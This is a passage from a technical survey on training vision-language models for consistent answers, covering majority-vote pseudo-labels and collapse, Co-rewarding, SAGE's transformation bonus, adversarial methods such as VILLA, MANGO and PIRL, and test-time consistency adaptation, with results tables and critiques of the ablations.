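In a linked pair, the reward for an answer depends on the probability of the matching answer to the other question instead of its own. If the model's preferences on the two questions match exactly, this makes no difference, and the answer that starts out most probable still wins. An answer that starts out more probable than a rival on both questions also stays more probable on both. If the correct answer starts out less probable than the same mistake under both wordings, exploration that treats all answers alike can't reverse their order.

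A linked question can change the winning answer when the two questions have different leading answers, as in the example with accuracies of 80% and 40%. Sampling more rollouts for one question cannot do this, because they all come from the same distribution. Hwang and Hwang derived their numerical boundaries for one question with one set of probabilities, so those boundaries do not automatically apply to linked questions.

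### Questions that share a model

The theory leaves out the fact that all questions train the same parameters. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained text models on mathematics with majority answers as labels, and compared each update with the one that correct labels would have produced. In a typical batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

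The rest of the batch can therefore outweigh a wrong label. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them, according to a first-order estimate.

Errors cancel in this way only if they point in different directions. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 30% of the correct rewards at random, the expected update shrank to 40% of its size but kept its direction. When they reversed the same share systematically, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed the right way. Correct labels also produced better final models than majority answers, even though the individual updates looked alike.

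This is less reassuring for vision-language models, because many of their known errors follow a common rule, such as saying "left", agreeing with the user or picking the first option, which produces the same kind of mistake on thousands of questions. Hwang and Hwang saw something similar in a language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. When trained on agreement among its own answers, the model mostly settled on the same letter for different questions. On some questions, its most common answer later changed to a different letter even though its answers had already collapsed, which should be impossible under the one-question theory.

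A high share of correct rewards doesn't rule out the problem either. *TRUER* (2026) audited majority rewards on mathematics problems and found that 94.67% were correct early in training and 94.21% at the end. These figures are high partly because wrong answers outside the majority receive no reward, which counts as correct. In the final stage, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

### Co-rewarding and labels from rephrased questions

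In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent collapse by taking labels from a second wording of each question. Their experiments use text-only models and mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B rephrases every question, then the model under training answers each version eight times. The most common answer to each version becomes the pseudo-answer for the other, and GRPO rewards rollouts that match it.

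The method makes collapse harder only to the extent that the two wordings lead the model to different mistakes. If the majority answer is wrong and the same for both wordings, the label is still wrong.

An ablation tests whether exchanging labels helps beyond the benefit of having twice as many questions. In the comparison run, the model trains on both versions of each question, but each version's label is the majority answer to that same version. The table shows the average of the published scores on four mathematics tests after training on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset.

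| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Own majority, original questions only | 58.6 | 38.8 |
| Own majority, both versions | 59.8 | 40.0 |
| Majority from the other version | 60.3 | 40.9 |

Exchanging the labels added 0.5 points for the larger model and 0.9 for the smaller, while the extra question wordings added 1.1 and 1.2. Most of the improvement over plain majority voting therefore comes from the extra wordings.

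Training with exchanged labels was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, another set of about 14,100 mathematics questions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 75.9% on GSM8K, a school-level mathematics test, after training on DAPO-14k, compared with 91.3% after training on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways.

A second version of the method worked better and doesn't need rephrased questions. A copy of the model, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the model's earlier weights, generates the pseudo-answers. This version remained stable on both datasets and scored 91.9% in the same GSM8K comparison. Its pseudo-answers became more accurate during training, while those from ordinary majority voting improved briefly and then fell to almost zero accuracy.

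In one of their examples of such a collapse, a model trained by majority voting worked through a nested fraction, correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then gave its final answer as 0. Exchanging labels between paraphrases doesn't help once a model answers 0 to every question, much as the medical model learned to answer "yes" to every question.

### How SAGE ties agreement to correctness

SAGE, the spatial-reasoning system that Liu and colleagues built around transformation rules, uses labels to avoid rewarding answers that agree but are wrong. It trains on 10,000 labelled questions about images and videos.

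#### Choosing which transformations to train on

SAGE regularly tests the model on up to 200 questions and their transformed versions, and sorts the pairs into four outcomes by whether each answer is correct. For each transformation rule, it calculates U, the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer, and J, the share with both correct. It ranks the candidate rules by U × J and trains on at most three at a time.

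A rule with a U of 0.3 and a J of 0.6 gets a priority of 0.18. A rule with a U of 0.5 and a J of 0.1 gets 0.05, because the model rarely gets both questions right. This ranking also helps keep rules with a badly wrong answer map low on the list, because a capable model has a high U but a low J on them. However, a rule that is wrong on only a fifth of its pairs could still rank well.

The pool changes as the model learns. SAGE retires a rule as mastered when U is at most 0.05 and J is at least 0.90. It occasionally retests retired rules and makes a rule a candidate again if U rises above 0.10 or J drops below 0.80. The gap between the two sets of thresholds keeps small measurement errors from moving a rule in and out of the pool. Every 100 steps, the model also proposes a new rule, and the training signal for proposals grows with U.

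#### The bonus

For each question, the model produces eight rollouts on the original input and four on the transformed one. Each rollout gets one reward for matching the correct answer and another for following the required format. SAGE then compares each original rollout with each transformed one and gives the pair a bonus if their answers fit the map and at least one is correct. ConVLM's agreement reward doesn't require either answer to be correct.

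With a valid one-to-one map, the condition is met only when both answers are correct. If the first answer is correct, it maps to the correct second answer, so a second answer that fits must be correct. If the second answer is correct, the first must be too, because only the correct first answer maps to it. A correct original rollout therefore receives a bonus of 0.3 times the share of transformed rollouts that are correct, and a wrong one receives no bonus. Each pair needs one label, from which the rule derives the other.

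Liu and colleagues also prove that the bonus often has no effect. Suppose accuracy rewards are 0 or 1, all eight original rollouts have the same format reward, and three of the four transformed rollouts are correct. The bonus raises the reward of every correct original rollout by 0.225 and leaves the wrong ones unchanged. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference in scale. If two of the eight original rollouts are correct, their advantages are +1.73 with or without the bonus. The bonus can change the advantages only when rewards vary in some other way, for example when a numerical estimate earns partial credit.

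Without the condition, an agreement reward doesn't cancel like this. Suppose all eight rollouts get a question wrong, so the accuracy reward provides no signal. If four of them are consistent with the equally wrong answers to the transformed question, they earn 0.3 and the other four earn 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight of 0.3, so the advantages are as large as if half the rollouts had been correct. SAGE's condition removes the reward in exactly these cases.

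#### What the ablations show

Liu and colleagues ran their ablations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column shows the model's average score on 13 video and spatial benchmarks, and the other columns come from a separate set of linked pairs.

| Training | Consistency | Joint correctness | Wrong agreement | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 24.1% | 37.3% | 43.8 |
| Original questions only | 62.3% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 47.7 |
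| Fixed pairs, no bonus | 68.9% | 35.3% | 33.6% | 51.4 |
| Fixed pairs, bonus for any agreement | 81.1% | 38.4% | 42.7% | 49.4 |
| Full SAGE with the bonus set to zero | 74.9% | 43.9% | 31.0% | 51.6 |
| Full SAGE | 75.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 52.9 |

Before training, 61% of the answer pairs that agreed were wrong, so this model was a poor candidate for a reward based on agreement alone. Rewarding any agreement gave the highest consistency in the table. Consistency was 12.2 points higher than with training on fixed pairs without a bonus, but 9.1 of those points came from additional agreement on wrong answers. The benchmark average fell by two points. This happened even though training also rewarded correct answers.

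Full SAGE's joint correctness is 10.4 points higher than that of a run trained on fixed pairs without a bonus, but the bonus is not the only difference between the two runs. Full SAGE also changes its transformations during training, and it combines the original and transformed questions in a single update. The other run updates the model on the original question first and then on the transformed one.

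Setting the bonus to zero within full SAGE, a fairer comparison, lowers joint correctness by 1.8 points and raises wrong agreement by 0.8 points. The other 8.6 points of the gap must come from the remaining differences between the runs. Increasing the bonus weight to 1.0 didn't help either. Joint correctness was 44.0%, almost the same as with no bonus, and wrong agreement was 33.0%.

The choice of transformations seems to matter more. Training on every applicable rule gave a joint correctness of 40.3%, and choosing rules at random gave 37.7%. Using only image changes gave 39.3% and using only text changes gave 35.6%, so the two kinds work better together. Without newly proposed rules, joint correctness fell to 35.7% and the benchmark average fell to 44.6. That average is lower than the 47.7 from training on the original questions alone, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Liu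 and colleagues say most of their results come from single runs, so differences of one or two points, including the effect of the bonus, could be chance.

The improvement extended to transformations that SAGE never used in training. Joint correctness on these rose from 22.3% to 43.1%, and consistency rose from 56.6% to 73.0%. About three in ten pairs still agreed on a wrong answer.

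## Training against the worst wording

Most of the methods so far train on paraphrases and altered images without first checking which ones cause mistakes. If a model answers a question correctly under nine wordings and wrongly under a tenth, a training step that samples one wording at random meets the failure only one time in ten. Adversarial training searches for the failure instead. An inner step looks for the permitted change that most increases the model's loss, and an outer step trains the model to answer correctly despite that change. For a model f with parameters θ, an input x with correct answer y, and a change δ no larger than ε, the objective is

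min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

People can also search for questions that a model gets wrong. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) had people question a leading VQA model about an image until it answered incorrectly. A wide range of other models also did badly on these questions, although accuracy on the standard VQA v2 test was then approaching human level. But people wrote new questions rather than rewording old ones, and hiring them for every training step would be impractical.

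A computer can search for the worst wording faster, but the search is hard because words don't change by small amounts. The computer can't add 0.01 to "fridge", and replacing "fridge" with another word may change the correct answer.

### VILLA and MANGO

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by changing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the model. Its method, VILLA, starts with a small random change to the embeddings, then adjusts it in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the change exceeds a limit, VILLA scales it back. It typically takes three steps, then updates the model with the gradients collected during them. For images, VILLA similarly changes features instead of pixels, using those that an object detector extracts from each region. It changes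 only one of the two inputs, text or image, at a time.

VILLA also adds a KL consistency loss between the answers to the clean and perturbed inputs. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned UNITER, a leading model at the time, in three ways to separate the effect of this loss from that of the adversarial loss. In the VCR column, a question counts as correct only if the model chose both the right answer and the right justification.

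| Fine-tuning of UNITER-base | VQA v2 | VCR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.70 | 57.31 |
| With adversarial loss | 72.82 | 58.73 |
| With adversarial loss and KL loss | 73.29 | 59.30 |

On VQA v2, most of the small gain came from the KL loss, while on VCR most came from the adversarial loss. Both tests use unaltered images and questions. Gan and colleagues wanted higher accuracy on ordinary inputs, and said they cared about how the perturbations affected this accuracy rather than what the perturbed inputs meant.

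*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) tested whether such training also helps with reworded questions and edited images. It introduced MANGO, which replaces VILLA's step-by-step search with a small neural network. This network learns to turn random noise into noise that increases the model's loss, while the model trains to reduce that loss. Because the network has only a few layers and could get stuck, MANGO regularly replaces it with a new one. MANGO also hides random image regions and inserts blank tokens into the questions. Each training step took 1.44 seconds, compared with 1.92 for VILLA.

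The table shows results for UNITER-base on the human rewordings that Shah and colleagues collected and on two sets of edited images. In the first set, the edit removes an object irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same. In the second, it removes one of the objects the model is asked to count, so the answer should change.

| Training | Accuracy on rewordings | Consensus Score | Inconsistent, irrelevant object removed | Inconsistent, counted object removed |
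|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.56 | 56.31 | 8.47% | 40.67% |
| VILLA | 65.35 | 57.93 | 7.07% | 38.28% |
| MANGO | 65.80 | 58.95 | 7.32% | 38.11% |

Both methods helped a little everywhere. The paper reports much larger headline gains because it compares MANGO with older models. On the counting questions, for example, it reports an improvement of 42.92 points over the previous best result. Switching to the larger UNITER model with ordinary training accounts for 41.78 of those points, and MANGO adds the other 1.14.

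The most direct test of whether the search is worthwhile is Li and colleagues' comparison of adversarial noise with random noise. Random noise in the word embeddings raised accuracy on rewordings by 0.17 points, and adversarial noise raised it by 0.80. Adversarial noise in the image features raised it by 0.86, even though the rewordings don't change the image. This suggests that the noise mainly reduces overfitting in general rather than teaching the model to cope with new wordings. On one test of logically combined questions, random word noise gave higher accuracy than adversarial noise, 54.59% compared with 52.95%.

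Li and colleagues say that they did not focus on adversarial robustness and leave it to future work. They measured MANGO's gains on wordings and edits that other researchers had already collected, so the gains do not show how well it would withstand an opponent who searches for new ones.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL) brings this approach to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule checks each answer. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs trained with RLVR often became more accurate with the prompt template used in training but less accurate with others. A template is the fixed text around a question, such as an instruction to put the final answer in a box.

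They trace part of the problem to the reward. The usual rule gives 1 if an answer is correct and in the requested format, and 0 otherwise. A model that identifies a tumour correctly but omits the required box therefore gets the same reward as one that identifies the wrong organ.

Tang and colleagues measure this confusion by the share of the reward's variance that reflects correctness. Let p_f be the probability that a rollout has the right format and p_c the probability that its answer is correct, and suppose that the two are independent. The reward is 1 with probability p_f p_c, so its variance is p_f p_c(1 − p_f p_c). Among correctly formatted rollouts, only correctness makes the reward vary, and these contribute p_f p_c(1 − p_c). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share:

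(1 − p_c) / (1 − p_f p_c)

If 60% of answers are correct and half have the right format, incorrect answers make up 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of those that are incorrect or misformatted. If 95% have the right format, the share rises to 0.4/0.43, or 93%. The reward is therefore least informative about correctness when the model is still learning the format.

PIRL replaces this reward with +1 for a correct answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 if the rule can't find an answer in that format. The next table shows how the change affects four rollouts.

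| Rollout | Usual reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Correct, not boxed | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, not boxed | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The new reward separates a wrong answer from a missing box, but it gives a higher score to a wrong answer in a box than to a correct answer without one. To distinguish between correct and wrong unboxed answers, PIRL adds a semantic score between 0 and 1 from a separate model that judges whether a response supports the right answer. This score has a weight of only 0.01, so it never changes the order of the three main outcomes.

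By the paper's own measure, the share of reward variance due to correctness, the three-valued reward reflects correctness less than the usual reward does. In the example, with the semantic score left out, this share falls from 57% under the usual reward to 16% under the three-valued one at 50% format compliance, and from 93% to 65% at 95% compliance. The variance due to correctness stays the same, but the extra penalty for a wrong format adds variance unrelated to correctness.

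Tang and colleagues prove that, with the semantic score included, the share has a lower bound that doesn't depend on format compliance. At a weight of 0.01, however, their formula puts this bound at no more than 0.0025%. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose and stress only that it doesn't depend on compliance. Under the same independence assumption, the share for the usual reward already has a much higher lower bound of 1 − p_c, or 40% in the example.

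PIRL standardises the main reward and the semantic score separately before combining them, which can give the semantic score more influence than its weight suggests. The proof doesn't cover this step, and no experiment tests its effect separately.

A better reward also can't fix the second problem that Tang and colleagues describe. Suppose every training prompt asks for the answer in a box, but 20% of users' prompts ask for it after the words "Final answer". A model that always uses a box and a model that follows the requested format both earn full reward in training, so training on this single template gives no reason to prefer the second. But the first model fails on the 20% of users' prompts that ask for the other format.

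### How PIRL searches for a harmful instruction

PIRL divides each input into an image, a question and an instruction about the answer's format. It searches for harmful changes only in the instruction:

1. PIRL draws one of five templates and starts with no change to the embeddings of its instruction.
2. The model produces four rollouts, and PIRL shifts the embeddings in a direction that makes low-reward rollouts more likely.
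3. If the shift is longer than 10% of the median length of an instruction embedding, PIRL shortens it to that limit.
4. PIRL repeats the second and third steps until it has made four shifts in all.
5. The model produces 16 rollouts under the changed instruction, and GRPO trains it on their rewards.

VILLA can calculate the most harmful direction from the gradient of its loss, but PIRL has to estimate it from sampled rewards because its checking rule has no usable gradient. Four rollouts give a noisy estimate, so the search may miss the worst change within the limit. PIRL uses each changed instruction for four model updates, which keeps the extra training time to about 25%.

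PIRL also adds a KL penalty with a weight of 1.0. For each token of a response, the penalty measures how much the model's probabilities under the changed instruction differ from those under the clean one. The clean probabilities are a fixed target, so the penalty only pulls the perturbed output towards the clean output. If the clean output is wrong, this pull is harmful, and only the reward counteracts it.

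The penalty is also stricter than the goal requires. It compares probabilities token by token, so it penalises a model for explaining the same correct answer in different words. Tang and colleagues use it because it is easy to optimise, but leave open whether lowering it makes the final answers agree more.

### Results with other templates

Tang and colleagues trained separate models on exam, medical and document questions. They then ran a template stress test, replacing the training template with one drawn from up to 15 others that keep the meaning. The table shows how many points of accuracy Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained or lost. "GRPO, five templates" uses ordinary GRPO with the same five templates as PIRL.

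| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 (maths and science) | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| MathVista (maths) | +1.2 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | +1.6 | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | −0.6 | −6.7 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| GMAI (general medicine) | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
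| DocVQA (documents) | +0.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Average | 0.0 | −2.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The untrained model was already steady on average, so GRPO caused most of the sensitivity that PIRL removes. PIRL's clearest improvements are on PathVQA and MathVista, while on GMAI it lost slightly more than GRPO. Tang and colleagues treat differences within about 1.5 points as inconclusive, including those on GMAI and many of those between PIRL and five-template training.

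A small drop is worth little if accuracy was low to begin with, so the averages over the seven tests are also informative:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training template | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stress test | Qwen3-VL-8B, training template | Qwen3-VL-8B, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.9% | 49.9% | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| GRPO | 52.2% | 49.2% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% | 57.0% | 56.1% |
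| PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% | 58.4% | 57.8% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing the template wiped out everything that GRPO had added. PIRL kept its gain and finished 2.3 points ahead of five-template training.

The benefit was smaller for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points under GRPO, 0.9 under five-template GRPO and 0.5 under PIRL. The abstract's statement that GRPO loses about 3% holds only for the older model. PIRL still had the highest accuracy in the stress test, but it already had most of its lead over five-template GRPO when tested with the training template. On GMAI, PIRL lost 2.7 points again, compared with 1.4 for GRPO.

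#### Dynamic evaluation

A second test makes broader changes. It rephrases questions, adds irrelevant sentences, shuffles or adds answer options, and crops, rotates or recolours images. Average accuracy fell much further:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −11.4 | −11.6 |
| GRPO | −14.8 | −14.7 |
| GRPO, five templates | −13.5 | −13.4 |
| PIRL | −12.9 | −12.6 |

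PIRL lost the least of the three trained versions, but more than the untrained model. It beat five-template training by less than a point on average. Its advantage was larger in radiology, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 7.3 points with PIRL, 9.1 with five templates and 12.1 with ordinary GRPO. Even there, the untrained model finished with the highest accuracy, 66.1% to PIRL's 65.3%.

These averages are difficult to interpret because a lower score may not mean the model is inconsistent. Tang and colleagues warn that some of the test's changes make a question harder or even alter its correct answer. Every version lost 47 to 49 points on MathVista, where the test turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and about 20 points on DocVQA, where it changes the page layout.

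### Training on several templates

Training on five templates removed about 62% of GRPO's average loss on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the stress test. It needs no adversary, KL penalty or new reward. PIRL uses the same five templates, so its results show what its other parts add. The ablation gives little evidence that each part matters. The table shows the average over the three exam tests. Its second row comes from the main results and the others from the ablation.

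| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change in the stress test |
|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | −0.6 |
| Three-valued reward and adversary, one template | −0.9 |
| Three-valued reward and five templates | 0.0 |
| Full PIRL | +0.6 |

Any one of these additions recovers most of the loss, and the last four rows lie within 1.5 points of one another. Tang and colleagues say the ablation does not establish that the new reward or the adversary is individually necessary once a model trains on several templates. They did not run the adversary with the usual reward. They also did not compare it with random changes to the embeddings, a comparison Li and colleagues made for MANGO, so the results do not show whether searching for a harmful instruction is better than changing the instruction at random. The ablation covers only exam questions, although PIRL's largest advantage over five-template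 training was in medicine.

Five templates may also be too few for a fair comparison. In *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) built a generator that fills 24 sentence patterns with synonyms to make about 15,000 templates. They fine-tuned two sizes of the VLM LLaVA-1.5 on the same 665,000 examples, with the number of templates ranging from 10 to 15,000, and tested them on 25 handwritten templates that the generator could not produce. Training with varied templates usually made accuracy higher and more consistent across templates.

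More templates did not always help. Average accuracy peaked at 5,000 templates for the 7-billion-parameter model and at 100 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models need fewer templates, but two models and only 100 questions from each of five benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule. They also chose the number of templates using the same benchmarks as in their final comparison, which probably inflates the reported gains of up to 10%. Still, both peaks are far above five, so the method compared with PIRL might have done better with a larger pool of templates.

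In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared varied templates with extra losses more carefully, using text-only models. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Simple methods of training on many templates matched or beat two methods that add a loss in most cases. Of those two, PPCL penalises differences between the output probabilities for two wordings, and CoIN uses a contrastive loss. The main exceptions were CoIN's average score on Qwen3-8B and PPCL's classification accuracy on Llama3.1-8B.

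PPCL made outputs agree more on validation data for the two Llama models, but this advantage disappeared on the new tasks. Training on varied templates had already reduced disagreement to between a half and a fifth of its level under single-template training, leaving little for the extra loss to reduce. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the weights of the extra losses for every model, so better settings might narrow the gap.

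The most reliable method used only one template in each batch. It raised Llama3.2-1B's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, where scores range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the reference answer. Putting all the templates for an example into the same batch worked less well. The updates for different templates then pulled 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

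Even after the best training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of performance. Neither added loss searches for the worst wording, so a method like PIRL might still do better. An average over templates can hide a gap this large. PIRL's stress test reports average accuracy over randomly drawn templates, so it doesn't measure the worst case that PIRL trains for.

### Changed embeddings and real sentences

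PIRL's search can also produce instructions that nobody could write. Each token has one fixed embedding, but the search can reach points that match no token. In an invented vocabulary with two-number embeddings, "box" might be at (1, 0) and "circle" at (0, 1). A shift of at most 0.1 can move "box" to (0.93, 0.07), which the model can process even though it isn't the embedding of any word.

PIRL's search also misses many ordinary rewordings, which matters more for users. Its shift changes the numbers at each position but can't add, remove or reorder words, while rewordings such as "Put the answer in a box" and "Your final response should appear inside a box" differ in length and word order. The stress test suggests that training against nearby embeddings may still help with such sentences, but the size limit doesn't guarantee it. Tang and colleagues describe the search as a practical approximation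 and leave a search over real word substitutions to future work.

The search also doesn't change the question itself. A model trained with PIRL might learn to handle a new request for a box without learning that "Is there a refrigerator?" and "Is there a fridge?" are the same question. The template stress test doesn't test this because it changes only the text around the question. The dynamic evaluation does rephrase questions, but its published averages mix rephrasing with changes to images, answer options and format.

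The image stays fixed during the main training too. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Tang and colleagues applied the search to the image, the instruction or both. Searching over the instruction provided most of the robustness to rewording, but robustness to image changes required searching over the image as well.

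## Enforcing agreement at test time

The methods so far all change a model before anyone uses it. Someone who can't retrain a model in advance can instead make several variants of each incoming question or image and adjust the outputs, or the weights, until the answers agree. No correct label is available at test time, so the target has to come from the model's own answers.

### Averaging the outputs

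The gentler option leaves the weights alone. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, give the model N variants of the input and average the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token v:

p̄(v) = (1/N) × the sum over all variants i of pᵢ(v)

The method adds the most probable token to a single answer shared by all variants, then repeats the calculation for the next token. The variants contain typos, missing words, and blurred or rotated images. Because a missing word can change a question's meaning, the method appends the original question to each altered one.

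The table shows an invented question whose correct answer is "yes". The numbers are the probabilities of "yes" under the user's wording and two paraphrases.

| Case | User's wording | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

In case A, the user's wording alone would give the wrong answer, "no", and averaging corrects it. In case B, the user's wording alone would give the correct answer, but averaging in the paraphrases makes it wrong. In case C, a majority vote would be correct, but the average is wrong because one high-confidence wrong answer outweighs two low-confidence correct ones.

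Kaya and colleagues also tested a version that fine-tunes the model on the averaged answer and restores the original weights before the next question. They used SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small VLM, on nine benchmarks. The original model scored below 10 on three of them, including 0.0 on two, which suggests that the scoring rejected its answers because of their format. The averages below treat those three separately.

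| Benchmarks | Unchanged model | Averaged outputs | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with an original score below 10 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 21.1 |
| Other six | 64.2 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| All nine | 43.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

Adapting the weights has the best overall average only because of three benchmarks on which the model started with very low scores. On the other six, averaging the outputs helped more, and adapting the weights lowered three of the six scores.

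### Test-Time Consistency step by step

The group behind MM-R3 developed a method that changes the weights for each input. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, update only the language-modelling head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this layer has 131 million parameters. Adaptation goes through these steps:

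1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the question, or an image network redraws the photograph in several styles.
2. The VLM answers every variant.
3. Two losses measure how far the answers differ, and one gradient step reduces them.
4. The third step repeats, usually for two updates in all, and the model answers again.

The first loss is the cross-entropy agreement loss. For each variant, it averages the token scores over all positions in the answer and converts them into one probability distribution, which discards word order. With pᵢ and pⱼ as the distributions for two variants, the loss is the average over all pairs of

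CE(pᵢ, pⱼ) + CE(pⱼ, pᵢ)

Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty. The loss therefore stays above zero when the variants agree but the model is unsure. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 under both of two wordings, the KL divergence is zero but this loss is 1.35. The loss falls to 0.11 if both probabilities are 0.99, so it also rewards confidence in an answer on which the variants already agree, whether or not that answer is correct.

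The second loss pulls every variant towards a single pseudo-answer. The method groups answers whose spelling is at least 85% similar, takes the largest group, and uses its most frequent answer as the target. Chou and colleagues therefore choose the target by vote, although the abstract describes a "self-averaged consensus". They give this loss twice the weight of the first.

An adaptive version allows up to four updates and keeps whichever model, including the unadapted one, gives the most similar answers. Because this rule measures only agreement, it can keep an update that makes the answers worse.

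Chou and colleagues describe the adaptation as local to one test point, which implies that the head returns to its original weights before the next input, but they do not state this. Without this reset, a mistake on one question could affect the answer to the next.

The published examples show adaptation both correcting an error and spreading one. Asked about a road sign in three wordings, a model answered "13th street" once and "roundabout", the correct answer, twice. After two updates, it answered "roundabout" every time. In another case, the model received an image of a television studio in four styles. It described a living room twice, an office once, and a "studio with camera, lights, and chairs" once. Only the studio answer was close to the truth, but after two updates all four answers described a living room.

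### Results on MM-R3

MM-R3 tests models on reworded questions, restyled images and images with an object partly masked. It counts two answers as consistent if a language model's similarity score for them exceeds 0.7. The table shows percentages before and after applying the adaptive version.

| Task and model | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded: LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6 → 79.1 | 36.2 → 39.6 |
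| Reworded: LLaVA-NeXT | 49.2 → 85.2 | 42.9 → 44.7 |
| Reworded: Qwen2-VL | 65.8 → 93.6 | 66.7 → 72.1 |
| Reworded: InternVL3 | 46.9 → 76.9 | 43.5 → 44.3 |
| Reworded: Idefics2 | 64.5 → 66.0 | 53.2 → 54.1 |
| Restyled: LLaVA-1.5 | 19.0 → 33.9 | 9.6 → 17.9 |
| Restyled: LLaVA-NeXT | 55.3 → 91.9 | 17.6 → 18.7 |
| Restyled: Qwen2-VL | 61.7 → 99.1 | 21.1 → 22.6 |
| Restyled: InternVL3 | 50.6 → 57.0 | 10.0 → 10.8 |
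| Restyled: Idefics2 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 17.2 → 18.9 |
| Masked: LLaVA-1.5 | 65.6 → 72.1 | 16.1 → 31.0 |
| Masked: LLaVA-NeXT | 32.1 → 95.2 | 30.2 → 32.3 |
| Masked: Qwen2-VL | 34.6 → 99.5 | 29.1 → 30.4 |
| Masked: InternVL3 | 90.1 → 91.3 | 18.8 → 18.8 |
| Masked: Idefics2 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 25.8 → 25.8 |

Consistency rose by an average of 24 points and accuracy by 3. The method did little for Idefics2. After adaptation, Qwen2-VL's answers on masked images were consistent almost every time but matched the correct answer less than a third of the time. The accuracy measure compares spelling, so it rejects some reasonable answers, but it does so both before and after adaptation.

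In their main test, Chou and colleagues scored each model on the same variants it had adapted to. They also ran a stricter test, adapting three of the models to one set of rewordings or image styles and scoring them on another. With two fixed updates, Qwen2-VL's consistency on reworded questions rose from 65.8% to 84.7%, compared with 90.4% in the main test. Most of the gain thus carried over to wordings the model had not adapted to.

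In this stricter test, the adaptive version lost its advantage and was less consistent than two fixed updates for all three models on both tasks. Choosing the stage at which a set of answers agrees most seems to overfit to that set.

An ablation on LLaVA-NeXT suggests that most of the effect comes from the vote. On reworded questions, the agreement loss alone raised consistency from 52.3% to 52.9% but lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 59.5%. The pseudo-answer loss alone raised consistency to 85.6% and accuracy to 66.7%. Using both losses gave 90.2% consistency and 66.0% accuracy. Each of these percentages matches a whole number out of 153, which would fit a test set of just 51 questions with three wordings each. Such a small test set may also explain why the starting accuracy is so much higher than in the main results.

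Adaptation can also affect accuracy on questions in their original wording. On OK-VQA, which tests outside knowledge, Chou and colleagues adapted each model to three paraphrases of a question and scored it on the original. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 58.6% for Qwen2-VL and from 54.7% to 56.1% for LLaVA-NeXT, but fell from 55.1% to 54.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

### When one version is more reliable

A vote counts all variants equally, even when one is usually more accurate. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) gave models the same image and multiple-choice question in both orders and found that the models answered more accurately when the image came first.

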